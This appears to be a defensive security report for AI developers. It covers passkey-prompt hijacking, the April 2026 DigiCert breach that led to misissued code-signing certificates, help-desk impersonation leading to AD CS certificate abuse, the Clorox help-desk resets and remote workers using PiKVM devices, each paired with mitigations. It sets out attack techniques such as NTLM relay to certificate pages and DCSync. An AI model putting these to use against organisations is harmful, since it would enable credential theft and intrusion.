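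A website can't detect this attack by checking the user-verification flag, because the victim did enter a PIN or pass a fingerprint check without knowing whose login they were approving.

The malware can also be on a remote computer that the victim connects to. By default, Remote Desktop passes passkey requests from the remote computer to the local one so that people can use their security keys while working remotely. If an engineer connects from a clean laptop to an infected shared server, malware on the server may therefore trigger a passkey prompt on the laptop. Some versions of Windows mark such prompts as coming from a remote session.

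### Getting the victim to approve a genuine prompt

In these attacks, Windows itself produces the prompt, which looks the same as the one the victim sees during a real login. But the victim may become suspicious if the prompt appears unexpectedly.

Grafnetter first tried to cover a legitimate prompt with one of his own, but Windows prevented this by allowing only one passkey request at a time. Waiting for the real login to finish and then showing a second prompt worked better. Logins sometimes fail for innocent reasons, so the user may assume the first attempt didn't work. If the user cancels, the malware can keep showing the prompt until the challenge expires. Grafnetter says several of his colleagues at SpecterOps admitted to approving such prompts by reflex.

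The prompt gives a careful user little to check. It names the requesting program only after the user clicks an icon, and Windows takes that name from a description inside the program file. Grafnetter gave his program the name and publisher of Microsoft Edge. He also found that a program can attach its prompt to another program's window, so that the request seems to come from the browser. Microsoft rated this flaw low severity and closed the case in June 2026 without a fix.

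In another version, malware inside the browser waits until the victim tries to log in to a website, then replaces the website's challenge with one from the attacker's own login to the same site. The victim approves a prompt they were expecting, the attacker gets the assertion, and the browser reports a timeout. The victim will probably just try again. Telling staff to reject unexpected prompts doesn't help here, because nothing unexpected happens until the login fails.

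Security keys don't solve the problem, because most have little or no display. In a separate study that Grafnetter summarises, researchers used a false screen to hide that a login was for a different service than the user intended, and about 95% of participants approved it. A display on the device helps only if the user can understand what it shows, as cryptocurrency companies have found with hardware wallets.

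Stopping the malware is therefore more promising than relying on the user to spot it. Grafnetter recommends blocking unauthorised programs and browser extensions, and raising an alert when a program other than a browser requests a passkey signature. That alert won't catch malware inside the browser, because the request comes from the browser itself. Some security software can detect code injected into the browser.

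### What challenge expiry and signature counters catch

An attacker may also be able to steal an assertion from a login the victim has just made. Grafnetter found that Windows 11 recorded complete assertions in an event log that any local user could read, except during private browsing. Entra ID accepted the same assertion more than once. Together, these flaws would have let an ordinary user of a shared computer log in as an administrator who had recently used it, even where company policy required phishing-resistant login.

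Challenge expiry limits the time available for such an attack. Entra ID's challenges were supposed to expire after five minutes but worked for up to ten, and Grafnetter argues that even 30 seconds would be enough for an automated attack. A website is better protected if it accepts each challenge only once. Entra ID issued signed challenges with an expiry time instead of keeping a record of each one, which Grafnetter attributes to a concern for speed and scale.

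A signature counter can also catch reuse. Suppose the victim logs in with a security key's 42nd signature. Once the website has recorded 42, it can reject another signature with that number. But if the malware freezes the browser and the attacker submits signature 42 first, the website accepts it and rejects the victim's copy. If the attacker tricks the victim into approving another login, the key produces signature 43, which passes the counter check.

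The table shows which checks stop each kind of attack. Expiry isn't included because it only sets a deadline for all three.

| What the attacker does | Accept each challenge once | Check the signature counter | Tie the challenge to a browser session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses an assertion after the victim has logged in | Stops it | Stops it if the key keeps a count | Stops it |
| Intercepts an assertion and submits it before the victim does | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Stops it |
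| Starts a login and has the victim's key sign the challenge | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

Microsoft fixed part of the problem. In May 2026, it began checking counters for security keys, and in July it released a Windows update that cuts the signatures in the log to six bytes, too short to reuse. But Windows Hello passkeys on devices registered with Entra ID always report a count of zero, so the counter check doesn't protect them.

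Google's cloud authenticator also reports a signature count of zero every time. Google told Unit 42 that a consistent count is hard to maintain when several devices can sign independently. Unit 42 replies that password managers with a central signing service could coordinate the count. Such a counter might reveal a copied passkey, because the copy's count and the original's would no longer match. It wouldn't reveal Unit 42's first two attacks, in which the real cloud authenticator makes every signature.

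### The case for passkeys

Both research teams still favour passkeys. Passkeys defeat the fake login pages that attackers can send to thousands of people at once, and a breached website holds only public keys. The attacks described by Unit 42 and Grafnetter generally require infecting a computer first, which is much harder to do on that scale.

Passwords would rarely do better than passkeys on an infected computer. Malware can record a password and a code as the user types them, and it can steal session tokens regardless of how the user logged in. Passkeys, even synced ones, are therefore still preferable to passwords. CyberArk's *The art of the invisible key*, the first article in the series that includes Unit 42's attacks, also states that synced passkeys have eliminated many traditional attacks, though attackers continue to adapt.

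Syncing also makes it easier to recover from a lost phone. The user signs in to the password manager on a new device and gets their passkeys back, without asking a help desk to reset anything. But the account holding the passkeys becomes a target. As Grafnetter points out, a phishing-resistant passkey may then depend on an ordinary password that an attacker can phish. Protecting that account with a separate security key would remove much of this risk.

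Attacks that require malware already on the computer are less of a concern for most people than for an AI developer. An attacker is unlikely to write malware for one person to get into a shopping account, but might do so to get model weights. Sykipot's operators wrote malware to target holders of defence smart cards.

### Comparing the three types of authenticator

The table covers Google-synced passkeys in Chrome on Windows, Windows Hello passkeys stored in a TPM, and separate security keys that require a touch. It assumes the malware runs with ordinary user rights.

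| Type | Can malware copy the key? | Can malware use it silently? | What does the user see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synced passkey | Yes, by stealing the Security Domain Secret during enrolment | Yes, on websites that don't enforce user verification. With a false verification key, on the others too | Nothing in the simplest attack. In the other two, an unexpected request for the recovery PIN |
| Device-bound passkey | Neither team found a way | Yes, in Mollema's demonstration against Entra ID. Grafnetter's attacks need the user's approval | Nothing in Mollema's demonstration. Otherwise, a genuine Windows prompt that may name the wrong program |
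| Separate security key | No, though researchers have extracted a key from one model in a laboratory | No, if the website rejects logins without user presence | A genuine prompt, then a touch. The login may appear to fail, or a second prompt may follow |

The condition for security keys matters because some will sign without a touch if the request doesn't ask for one. Grafnetter describes an older attack that removed the touch requirement from the request and obtained a signature wirelessly from a key in the victim's pocket. The website can prevent this by checking the flags in the response or by registering the key so that it always demands user verification.

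Grafnetter considers synced passkeys acceptable for everyday accounts but recommends device-bound ones for high-value accounts, such as those of cloud administrators. At an AI developer, these would include the accounts of anyone who can release software, reset other people's logins or reach the storage that holds model weights. The company should require attestation when these employees register a key, and accept only security key models it has approved. A written policy isn't enough, because an employee can save a passkey in Google Password Manager by accident.

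## DigiCert, April 2026: from a support chat to signed malware

In April 2026, an attacker infected the computers of two support analysts at DigiCert and used one of the computers to obtain code-signing certificates in other companies' names. DigiCert, a certificate authority, checks a software publisher's identity before issuing it a certificate. Windows trusts DigiCert by default, so anyone who holds one of these certificates and its key can release programs that appear to come from the company named in the certificate.

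The attacker read a code on a support analyst's screen, and that code was enough to collect a certificate that DigiCert had approved for someone else. The attacker didn't copy a key or break into the systems that issue certificates.

DigiCert published its account as Bug 2033170 in the public tracker where Mozilla follows certificate authorities' mistakes. It updated the report several times, and Security Now!'s *DigiCert does it right* (2026) quotes the final version at length.

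### Fifteen days in April

On 2 April, someone posing as a customer opened a chat with DigiCert's support team and sent a ZIP file that supposedly held a screenshot but contained a .scr file, the Windows format for screensavers. Windows runs screensavers as programs, so an analyst who opened the file would start the malware.

DigiCert's security controls blocked four attempts to deliver the file. These controls included CrowdStrike, endpoint-protection software that watches a computer for malicious programs. The fifth infected an analyst's computer, which DigiCert calls ENDPOINT1. According to Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*, the analyst kept trying to open the file because opening customers' files is part of the job.

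Repeated attempts favour the attacker. If a company's controls catch 90% of malicious files and each attempt is independent, five attempts have a 41% chance of getting at least one file through. These figures are illustrative, and an attacker who alters the file after each failure may do better. Suspending the chat after the first blocked file would prevent the other four attempts, at least until the attacker opened a new chat.

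DigiCert's Trust Operations team detected the infection on 3 April, isolated ENDPOINT1 and concluded that it had contained the incident. But the attacker had also used the support channel to infect ENDPOINT2, another analyst's computer, which had no CrowdStrike software to raise an alarm. NewMaxx (2026) notes in *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* that the investigators hadn't checked whether every exposed analyst's computer had the software.

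The dates don't quite fit DigiCert's explanation. It says it missed ENDPOINT2 on 3 April because the machine didn't have CrowdStrike, but it dates the infection to 4 April. The malware may have arrived earlier and only become active on the 4th, the date VPN Central's *DigiCert breach exposed EV code signing certificates* gives for the first unauthorised activity. If the infection happened on the 4th, no search on the 3rd could have found it, but blocking screensaver files in the chat on the 3rd would have prevented it.

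On 5 April, DigiCert received the first outside report of malware signed with one of the certificates. Certificate authorities routinely get such reports, usually because a publisher has lost control of its key, and respond by revoking that publisher's certificate. DigiCert handled the early reports this way, one at a time, and so didn't connect them with the infection it had just dealt with.

More reports followed. An outside researcher noticed a pattern in the misused certificates and raised it with the support team. On 14 April, Trust Operations reopened the investigation and found that ENDPOINT2 had been compromised. The attacker had had access to that computer for ten days. DigiCert revoked the affected certificates between 14 and 17 April. It admitted that it had been lucky, and that without the researcher's tip "active certificate theft might still be running today".

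### Why ENDPOINT2 had no protection

Accounts of the missing protection differ, partly because DigiCert revised its own. On 4 May, Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) quoted an earlier version, which described ENDPOINT2's CrowdStrike sensor as "absent, degraded, or non-reporting", and interpreted this as a misconfigured sensor. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* referred to malfunctioning security software. According to DigiCert's final report, nobody had installed CrowdStrike on ENDPOINT2. Hackread corrected its article after DigiCert clarified the point.

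DigiCert can't explain the omission. It set up the computer more than three years earlier and keeps the relevant logs for only three years.

CrowdStrike was running on ENDPOINT1, but with a prevention setting below DigiCert's own standard, so the malware started before the software blocked it. The software still raised an alert, which is why DigiCert found that infection within a day.

CrowdStrike's records can show a weak setting or a sensor that has stopped reporting, but a computer that never had the sensor won't appear in them. Finding such a computer requires comparing the records with a separate source, such as a list of the computers staff log in from.

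### What Okta FastPass checked

From ENDPOINT2, the attacker entered the internal support portal, where analysts look up customers' accounts. DigiCert protected the portal with FastPass, a passwordless login from Okta, which manages logins for other businesses.

When an employee sets up FastPass, an Okta app creates a key on their computer. At each login, the app signs a challenge with that key, which proves possession of the enrolled computer. It can do this without prompting the employee. A company can choose to require user verification as well. Chrome's two enrolment keys have a similar division of roles.

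FastPass resists phishing, but here the attacker used the real portal from the analyst's own computer, so the possession check correctly confirmed that the request came from that computer. Once malware is running on a computer, that confirmation is weak evidence of who is making the request.

DigiCert listed FastPass among the things that went wrong. According to Botcrawl's summary of the report, *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident*, FastPass allowed a compromised device to meet the login requirements for a sensitive portal. Hackread adds that the portal required no further proof of identity from the attacker. Neither account makes clear whether the malware used FastPass to sign a new login or took over a session the analyst had already opened. A fingerprint check could have interrupted a new login but would not have affected an open session.

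Okta lets companies add conditions about the state of the device, including reports from endpoint-protection software such as CrowdStrike, so that detecting malware doesn't depend on the possession check. A rule based on these reports could have kept ENDPOINT2 out of the portal if it treated a missing report as a failure. It would have been less reliable for ENDPOINT1, where the software was present but slow to act.

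### From viewing an account to obtaining a certificate

The certificates were of the extended validation (EV) type, for which a certificate authority checks the applicant's identity more thoroughly than usual. A customer normally obtains one from DigiCert as follows:

1. The customer orders a certificate.
2. DigiCert checks that the company exists and that the order is genuine, then approves it.
3. The customer receives an initialization code for the order.
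4. The customer plugs in a hardware token and types the code into a DigiCert program, the Hardware Certificate Installer.
5. The token creates a key pair, and DigiCert issues a certificate that ties the customer's name to the new public key.

DigiCert does its identity checks in step 2, but by step 4 it recognises the customer only by the code. Security engineers call such a code a bearer credential because it works for anyone who has it.

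The support portal let analysts see an account as the customer saw it. DigiCert had restricted this function so that analysts couldn't use it to manage the customer's account, users or API keys (the secrets that let programs use an account), or to submit or change orders. But they could see the initialization codes for orders that DigiCert had approved and the customer had not yet collected.

In DigiCert's words, "Possession of an initialization code, combined with an approved order, is sufficient" to obtain the certificate. DigiCert had already approved orders for real customers, so the attacker only had to find one at the right stage and copy its code.

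The restrictions on the view-as-customer function didn't prevent this because they applied only to what an analyst could do inside the portal. A certificate is collected outside the portal, in the installer, which doesn't check how the person entering the code got it. An analyst allowed to view a code could therefore obtain the certificate, even though DigiCert never meant to let support staff do this.

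Botcrawl reports that DigiCert had treated the codes as intermediate data in the ordering process and assumed that only verified customers would have them. Its threat model didn't include malware on an analyst's computer, so showing the codes to support staff seemed to carry little risk.

Other companies' support tools can have the same flaw. NewMaxx advises looking for API keys, one-time codes and recovery secrets that staff can see while helping a customer. At an AI developer, an exposed API key could let an intruder use the company's models at the customer's expense, and perhaps reach data the customer stored there. The company has to check what an intruder could do elsewhere with each value the support tool displays, because a review of the actions staff can take in the tool would miss this problem.

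### Why the hardware rule didn't help

The CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of certificate authorities and software makers, sets the rules for issuing code-signing certificates. Since June 2023 it has required the private key for every such certificate to be created and kept in certified hardware. EV certificates already had a similar requirement. The rule addresses a common theft, in which an attacker copies a publisher's key from a file on a developer's computer.

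At DigiCert, the attacker could comply with the rule. heise's *After malware attack* reports that collecting a certificate required the code, a hardware token and DigiCert's software. Tokens are sold commercially, and the software is meant for customers to run on their own computers. The attacker could create a new key on a token, protect it properly and receive a certificate in somebody else's name.

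A certificate authority can check that a key is in genuine hardware, but that check doesn't show who owns the hardware. Attestation for passkeys has the same limit.

DigiCert's attacker held the key and knew its PIN, so they could sign as many programs as they liked, at any hour. This gave them more than Sykipot got by hijacking smart cards, which only let it borrow the keys. Isolating the analysts' computers stopped the attacker from collecting more certificates but didn't disable the ones they already had, so DigiCert had to revoke each one.

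An AI developer could therefore protect its own signing key perfectly and still find malware signed in its name. Its signing log would show nothing unusual, because the false signatures come from a different key. The developer can shorten the period of risk by collecting each certificate promptly, since the attacker could use only the codes for undelivered orders. It can also watch for programs signed in its name with a certificate it never received. Website owners can search public logs of newly issued web certificates, but no comparable logging rule covers code signing, so a publisher may first learn of a false certificate from a malware researcher.

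### The certificates and the malware

DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attacker. Outside researchers had reported 11 of the 27 after finding them on malware, and DigiCert found the other 16 itself. It revoked the remaining 33 as a precaution because it couldn't confirm that the real customers controlled them. In the list attached to DigiCert's report, heise counts 61 certificates for organisations in thirteen countries. It isn't clear why there is an extra one.

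SecurityWeek connects only the 11 reported certificates with malware, and DigiCert's first summary referred to "a few". Some accounts, including heise's, state that the attacker signed malware with all 27, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The attacker held the other 16, or was at least linked to them, but may not have used every one before DigiCert revoked it.

The names on the certificates included Lenovo, Kingston, Shuttle and Palit, all makers of computers or components. heise also names the Chinese technology company Tencent and DigiFors, a German security firm. DigiCert's checks on these companies may have been sound, but it gave the resulting certificates to someone else.

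The malware is known as Zhong Stealer, although researchers quoted by Security Now! think it behaves more like a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the victim's computer. It typically arrives by email, disguised as an image or screenshot. When the victim opens the file, it displays a decoy picture while downloading more malware from a cloud storage service. The file that infected DigiCert closely resembled these, and heise describes the group behind the malware as specialists in attacking customer service staff. A valid signature from a known manufacturer gives such files a better chance of getting past security software.

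DigiCert named the malware in its report but didn't say who was behind it. A researcher known as Squiblydoo attributed the certificates to GoldenEyeDog, a Chinese crime group also called APT-Q-27.

### Revocation and its side effects

DigiCert revoked each certificate within 24 hours of identifying it and backdated the revocation to the day of issue. Signed programs often carry a timestamp, and Windows may continue to accept a program signed before its certificate's revocation date. If DigiCert had used the actual date, Windows might still have accepted malware that the attacker had already signed and timestamped.

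Backdating may also make genuine software fail the signature check, if any of the 33 customers had collected their certificates and released software signed with them. NewMaxx says this depends on how each system handles timestamps and revoked certificates, and advises affected publishers to sign and release their software again. DigiCert also cancelled pending orders from the period, so some customers had to start over.

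The 24-hour figure counts from when DigiCert knew about a certificate, so the attacker could have had longer than that to use it. If the attacker collected a certificate on 4 April and DigiCert identified it on 17 April, the attacker would have had a valid certificate for about thirteen days.

A second disruption began on 30 April, when an update to Microsoft's Defender antivirus software caused it to flag two DigiCert root certificates as malware and remove them from some Windows computers. Computers trust a certificate because they trust the root certificate it was issued under, so the affected computers could stop trusting programs and websites with valid DigiCert certificates. Microsoft soon corrected the error and restored the roots.

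DigiCert's public statement, *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (Hanspal, 2026), calls the April breach "a separate event", and heise doubted that the breach and the false alarms were connected. But Microsoft connected them, saying it had added detections in response to reports of compromised certificates and that those detections had mistakenly triggered the false alarms. The attacker never controlled the root certificates.

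### Blocking dangerous files

DigiCert now restricts the file types people can send through its support chat or attach to support cases in Salesforce, which it uses to manage customer requests. This restriction would have blocked the screensaver file, and customers don't need to send screensavers to get help with certificates.

A list of forbidden file types is easy to get wrong, however. Windows can run malicious content from many formats, and NewMaxx names seven that companies should block, including shortcuts and disk images. An attacker can also send a link, or put the malware in a document that the company has to accept. It would be safer to allow only a few formats, such as plain images, and have the server convert each file to a fresh copy before an analyst opens it.

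Training is unlikely to be enough, because support staff's job requires them to open strangers' files all day. NewMaxx therefore suggests that they work in a temporary, isolated desktop with no route to internal portals. Malware could still infect the desktop, but there would be no logged-in session there with access to customers' accounts.

### Hiding the initialization codes

DigiCert's most important change, made on 14 and 15 April, was to hide the codes from analysts who were viewing an account as a customer. It hid them in both the portal's interface and its API, which programs use to request the same data. If the web page had only covered the codes with asterisks while the server still sent them, malware on an analyst's computer could have read them from the data behind the page.

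This fix works even if the attacker fully controls an analyst's computer and session, because neither ever receives the code. It also disrupts support work little, since an analyst can probably help with most orders without seeing the code. If a customer loses a code, the portal can send a new one directly to the customer.

The codes remain bearer credentials, so an attacker who takes over a customer's account, or the mailbox where the code arrives, might still collect the certificate. DigiCert could reduce this risk by also requiring customers to log in from the installer, or to register a specific token when ordering. A stolen code would then not work with the attacker's token.

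DigiCert could also look for cases where someone uses one internet address to collect certificates issued to several customers. Its report lists seven addresses from which the attacker installed certificates. If the list is complete, the attacker must have collected at least four of the 27 certificates from the same address. A contractor may legitimately install certificates for several clients, but when someone uses one address to collect them for unrelated manufacturers in different countries, DigiCert should check before issuing the next.

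### Stricter login to the portal

DigiCert disabled FastPass for the support portal and, SecurityWeek reports, began enforcing multi-factor authentication for administrative work. PrivacySavvy's *DigiCert Breach Leads to Theft of Code-Signing Certificates Used in Malware Campaigns* describes the new requirement as phishing-resistant login for support staff.

Phishing resistance alone adds no protection against this attacker, because FastPass already had it. Any improvement depends on whether the new method requires the analyst to touch a security key. Even then, malware can use a session the analyst has already opened, and at a support desk that session may last most of the working day.

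Extra checks are more useful just before a session does something serious. NewMaxx recommends two-person approval for any portal operation that creates a credential. At DigiCert, the second person should work outside the support team, since the attacker reached two of its analysts within days through the same chat channel. Two-person approval would be a heavy burden if it applied to every account an analyst opened, so it makes sense only once the company has separated ordinary viewing from the few actions that lead to a certificate.

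SecurityWeek also lists better logging among the changes. With a record of every code that an analyst's session displayed, DigiCert could work out which customers an intruder had exposed, and might have to revoke fewer certificates as a precaution than the 33 it revoked in April.

### Checking that endpoint protection is running

DigiCert's remaining fix is to check that endpoint protection is present and working on its staff's computers. This check might have revealed, years before the attack, that ENDPOINT2 had no sensor. It would also have helped the investigators on 3 April, when they judged the incident from sensor data and took the lack of data from ENDPOINT2 as a sign that nothing was wrong there.

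Security software can stop working and new computers arrive every week, so an occasional audit leaves gaps. The company can close them by making the check a condition of logging in to the portal. An unprotected computer then loses access at once, and its user will probably complain to the IT department. Malware with enough control of a computer may be able to fake a healthy report, but the portal would at least reject computers that send no report.

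Even a working sensor can miss new malware, as the delay on ENDPOINT1 suggests, so DigiCert can't rely on endpoint protection to keep its customers' certificates safe. Hiding the codes protects the certificates when the sensor fails.

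## Help-desk impersonation: taking over the computer or the account

DigiCert's attacker posed as a customer and had to get malware past the company's security software. Help-desk impersonation can instead begin with a conversation. Some attackers call an employee, claim to be from IT support and ask for control of the employee's computer. Others call the help desk, claim to be an employee and ask for a new password or login method.

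An attacker who poses as a technician takes over the employee's computer and can use any keys the employee has unlocked. If the attacker instead poses as the employee, they get the account itself, with their own login method, so the real employee's hardware can't keep them out, however well it protects the old key.

### Two intrusions that began on Teams

*From help desk impersonation to AD CS abuse* (Patil, Birch and Tzhori, 30 October 2026) describes two such intrusions that Microsoft investigated. The attackers contacted employees through Microsoft Teams, which lets people in different organisations message and call each other. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Pose as IT Support on Microsoft Teams* (2026), they used outside accounts with names that suggested the company's support team.

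The attackers persuaded employees to open Quick Assist, a remote-help tool built into Windows, and share the connection code. This gave the attackers control of the screen and keyboard. They then copied their own software onto the computer, in a folder named to look like a Windows update. They didn't exploit any flaw in Teams. Microsoft hasn't linked them to a known group.

Such calls were already common. Microsoft had warned about them in April, and it described another campaign in September. Clubic's *Microsoft alerte sur une nouvelle arnaque au faux support informatique via Teams* lists the excuses those callers gave, including a security update, an account check and a spam filter that needed reinstalling. Some victims didn't use Quick Assist. TechInformed's *Microsoft warns Teams IT scams can reach critical systems* explains that an employee could also hand over control by approving a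 request during a Teams screen share.

A live caller can also get around a touch requirement by asking the employee to touch the security key "to test it". In these two intrusions, the attackers instead targeted the system that issues login certificates.

### How an ordinary employee could get an administrator's certificate

Many companies keep their staff and computer accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory for internal networks. Servers called domain controllers hold the directory and check logins. Active Directory Certificate Services (AD CS) issues certificates that people and computers can use to log in without a password.

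Each certificate ties an account name to a public key. At login, the domain controller confirms that the company's service issued the certificate and that the holder has the matching private key, then logs the holder in as the named account. Smart cards work the same way, so an attacker with a certificate in an administrator's name can log in as if they had that administrator's smart card.

AD CS templates set who may request a certificate, what it can be used for and whose name goes on it. In the first intrusion, the attackers found a template with a weakness called ESC1. It accepted requests from ordinary users, produced certificates that worked for logins, and let the requester choose the name. An ordinary user could therefore get a certificate in someone else's name and log in as that person.

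The security firm TrustFoundry reports in *Understanding Active Directory Certificate Services* that ESC1 and ESC8 are the AD CS misconfigurations it sees most often in its tests. SpecterOps described both in 2021.

### Eleven certificates and one exempt account

The attackers first targeted three employees and took over one workstation, from which they obtained certificates for three highly privileged accounts. Microsoft's Defender software automatically blocked those accounts and ended their sessions.

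About 90 minutes later, the attackers targeted 16 employees, took over a second workstation and obtained certificates for eight more privileged accounts. Defender had blocked the accounts the attackers were using, but the faulty template was evidently still issuing certificates.

Within seconds of getting one of these certificates, the attackers logged in to a domain controller and began copying password data. They used DCSync, which imitates the requests that domain controllers make to keep their copies of the directory identical. Defender interrupted the copying, but Microsoft didn't say how much data the attackers had already obtained. Defender also blocked more than 1,000 later attempts to open files or log in.

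Someone had exempted one privileged account from Defender's automatic response, and the attackers used it to reach a file server and copy data to a server outside the company. IntelFusions' *Fake IT help desk calls lead to stolen admin certificates* (2026) reports that some files were three years old and that the attackers ran 20 transfers at once. An AI developer's egress limit should therefore apply to the total data leaving the network, because an attacker could get around a per-connection limit by opening more connections.

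### Borrowing a domain controller's login

In the second intrusion, ESC1 wasn't available, so the attackers used ESC8. This weakness involves a web page where computers can request certificates using NTLM, an older Windows login protocol. NTLM asks the computer to answer a challenge, and the attackers passed the challenge to a more powerful machine:

1. They made a domain controller try to log in to a system they controlled.
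2. That system contacted the certificate page and received a challenge.
3. It passed the challenge to the domain controller, which answered it.
4. It sent the answer to the certificate page, which issued a certificate in the domain controller's name.
5. The attackers used the certificate to get a Kerberos ticket, the Windows counterpart of a session token, as the domain controller.

Defender raised alerts and the customer isolated the workstation. IntelFusions reports that Microsoft saw the attackers get no further.

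Microsoft recommends removing certificate pages the company doesn't need, turning off NTLM on the rest where possible, and requiring Extended Protection for Authentication. Extended Protection is a form of channel binding, so an answer the domain controller gives to the attackers' system won't work on the certificate page. It helps here because the attackers were between two machines and didn't control either one.

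### Why a new password or a rebuilt laptop isn't enough

A certificate login doesn't use the account's password, so changing the password has no effect on it. Rebuilding the employee's laptop doesn't help either if the attacker keeps the certificate and its private key somewhere else. The certificate keeps working until it expires or the company revokes it.

The company has to find the attacker's certificates before it can revoke them. Investigators who search only for certificates in the deceived employee's name will miss the important ones, which name administrators. They need a record of which account made each request, so Microsoft advises turning on auditing for Active Directory Certificate Services. A request from an ordinary employee for a certificate in an administrator's name should also trigger an immediate alert.

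Revoking the certificate may not end sessions that are already open, so Microsoft recommends checking active Kerberos tickets separately. If the attacker has copied password data from a domain controller, the targeted company also has to change the affected passwords.

### Stopping the fake technician

An employee who gets an unexpected support call should hang up and contact the help desk through a number or channel they already know. TechRadar's *IT helpdesk impersonation hits Microsoft Teams once again* says Microsoft also suggests phrases that help-desk staff can use to identify themselves. A single company-wide phrase would probably leak the first time an employee repeated it to a fake technician. A separate code for each support request, which the employee can look up on an internal page, would be safer.

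Teams now displays a warning throughout a suspicious call, and Clubic reports that this is on by default. But warnings work only if the employee heeds them, and TechInformed notes that victims in the September campaign overrode them. In the first of the October intrusions, the attackers needed only one of 16 people to cooperate in the second round of calls.

A company can rely less on its employees' judgement by blocking Teams contact from organisations it hasn't approved. It can also remove Quick Assist, turn off remote control in meetings with outsiders, and use a support tool that only its own technicians can operate. These restrictions will inconvenience teams that work with many outside partners. An AI developer could apply them first to employees who can release software or access model weights.

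### The calls to Clorox's help desk

The best-documented case of the opposite deception is the August 2023 attack on Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products. In July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* goes through the complaint call by call. The complaint is one side's account, but it includes partial transcripts of the calls.

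According to the complaint, someone phoned the help desk on 11 August and asked for a new password for an employee's Okta account. The agent told the caller to connect to Clorox's private network first, and the caller said they had no password for that either. The agent reset both passwords. *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (Insurance Journal, 2025) quotes a transcript in which the agent responds to a similar claim with "So let me provide the password to you OK?"

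The caller then said the employee's Microsoft multi-factor authentication wasn't working, and the agent reset that too. In further calls the same day, the help desk reset the Microsoft authentication and the Okta credentials again. It also changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes, so future codes would go to the attacker.

The attacker used this access to study the company and chose a second employee, who worked in IT security. In two more calls, the attacker got that employee's authentication methods reset, then used the account to gain privileged access to the network. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion within three hours but had to take its systems offline and stop manufacturing. It puts the damage at $380 million, including $49 million for repairs. It has received $100 million from insurers.

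Clorox says its rules required agents to verify callers with a tool called MyID. If MyID wasn't available, agents had to ask for the employee's username and manager's name. After a reset, they had to email both the employee and the manager. The complaint alleges that the agent did none of this for the first employee.

The fallback questions were weak in any case. Outsiders can often find a manager's name online, and the attacker could probably look up both answers on Clorox's network by the time they impersonated the second employee. The email to the manager might have been more useful, provided the manager read it in time.

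### Cognizant's reply and the state of the case

Cognizant said that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", that it had performed these reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also called Clorox's internal security "inept". Cognizant didn't explain in this reply why its agents would have reset accounts without checking who was calling. But it has a point about the scale of the damage, since a company should be able to survive the takeover of two employees' accounts.

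Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant is still in progress. Clorox sued for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation (TechRadar, *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*). In March 2026, a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the suit go ahead (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

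The companies' 2013 contract limited the damages Clorox could claim, but made exceptions for gross negligence and certain duties concerning data. The law firm Hunton explains in *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* that the court declined to strike the $380 million claim at this stage. The court also treated password and authentication resets as critical security work rather than routine administration. It hasn't decided whether Clorox's allegations are true.

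Even winning in court would be a poor remedy for an AI developer, because damages can cover lost sales but can't retrieve a stolen copy of its model weights.

### Persuading a user to choose a weaker login

An attacker can also get around a strong login method by convincing the employee not to use it. *Threat actors* (Winterford, 2025) describes a campaign in which attackers posed as a company's chief executive on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They sent employees a link and asked them to sign in without Okta FastPass.

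The link led to a fake login page that relayed the login to the real site and could collect the password, any one-time code and the session token. FastPass doesn't work through such a page, so the attackers asked employees to log in without it.

In earlier attacks, callers told privileged users to unplug their security keys. More recently, attackers have used pages that make a working key appear defective, to get the employee to choose another sign-in method. Attackers also use persuasion on outsiders a company depends on, including the maintainers of software packages.

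Winterford recommends requiring phishing-resistant login in the access policy, so that the system rejects a password and code even when the employee tries to use them. Giving everyone a security key isn't enough if passwords and codes still work. Okta sells FastPass, so it has an interest in this advice, but the same rule works with security keys and smart cards from other companies.

The rule also creates more work for the help desk, because an employee whose key really is broken can no longer use a text-message code instead and has to ask the help desk to restore their access.

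### Remote employees who aren't who they claim to be

In some cases, the impostor already has a job at the company. Microsoft's *Imposter for hire* describes an investigation that traced four user accounts to Jasper Sleet, its name for North Korean workers who get remote IT jobs under false identities. Someone had connected small remote-control devices called PiKVMs to the computers the employer had issued.

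Such a device plugs into a computer's video output and USB port. It sends the screen image over the internet and passes back the operator's typing and mouse movements as though they came from an ordinary keyboard and mouse. Because the device needs no software on the computer, endpoint protection has no malicious program to find.

The way the device works also determines which login checks it defeats:

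| Check | What happens with a remote-control device attached |
|---|---|
| Managed device | Passes, because the login comes from the company's own laptop |
| Location | Passes if the laptop is where the employee claims to live |
| PIN | Passes, because the operator knows the PIN and types it remotely |
| Touch on a security key | Fails, unless someone near the laptop touches the key |
| Fingerprint or face | Fails, unless the person near the laptop is the one who enrolled |

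A touch requirement is thus the first check in the table to cause the operator real trouble, but it only makes them depend on an accomplice. The person who attached the device may be able to touch the key several times a day. A fingerprint or face check isn't much better here, because the company may have enrolled the impostor as the genuine employee.

Microsoft says the devices were also used to take data out of the company. Images of the screen leave through the device's own internet connection, so an egress limit on the company's network may not count them. This is a practical way to steal passwords or short pieces of code. Model weights are far too large to copy from a screen, but the operator could use the employee's access to send them out by another route.

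Microsoft recommends stricter checks before hiring, giving each employee only the access they need, and monitoring for unapproved devices such as PiKVMs. Since such a device may imitate an ordinary keyboard, an AI developer shouldn't rely on detection alone. The developer can require new staff with sensitive access to collect their laptop and security key in person, from someone who checks their identity document against the person who was interviewed. For the most sensitive work, it can require them to use computers in its own offices.

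### A recovery procedure for sensitive accounts

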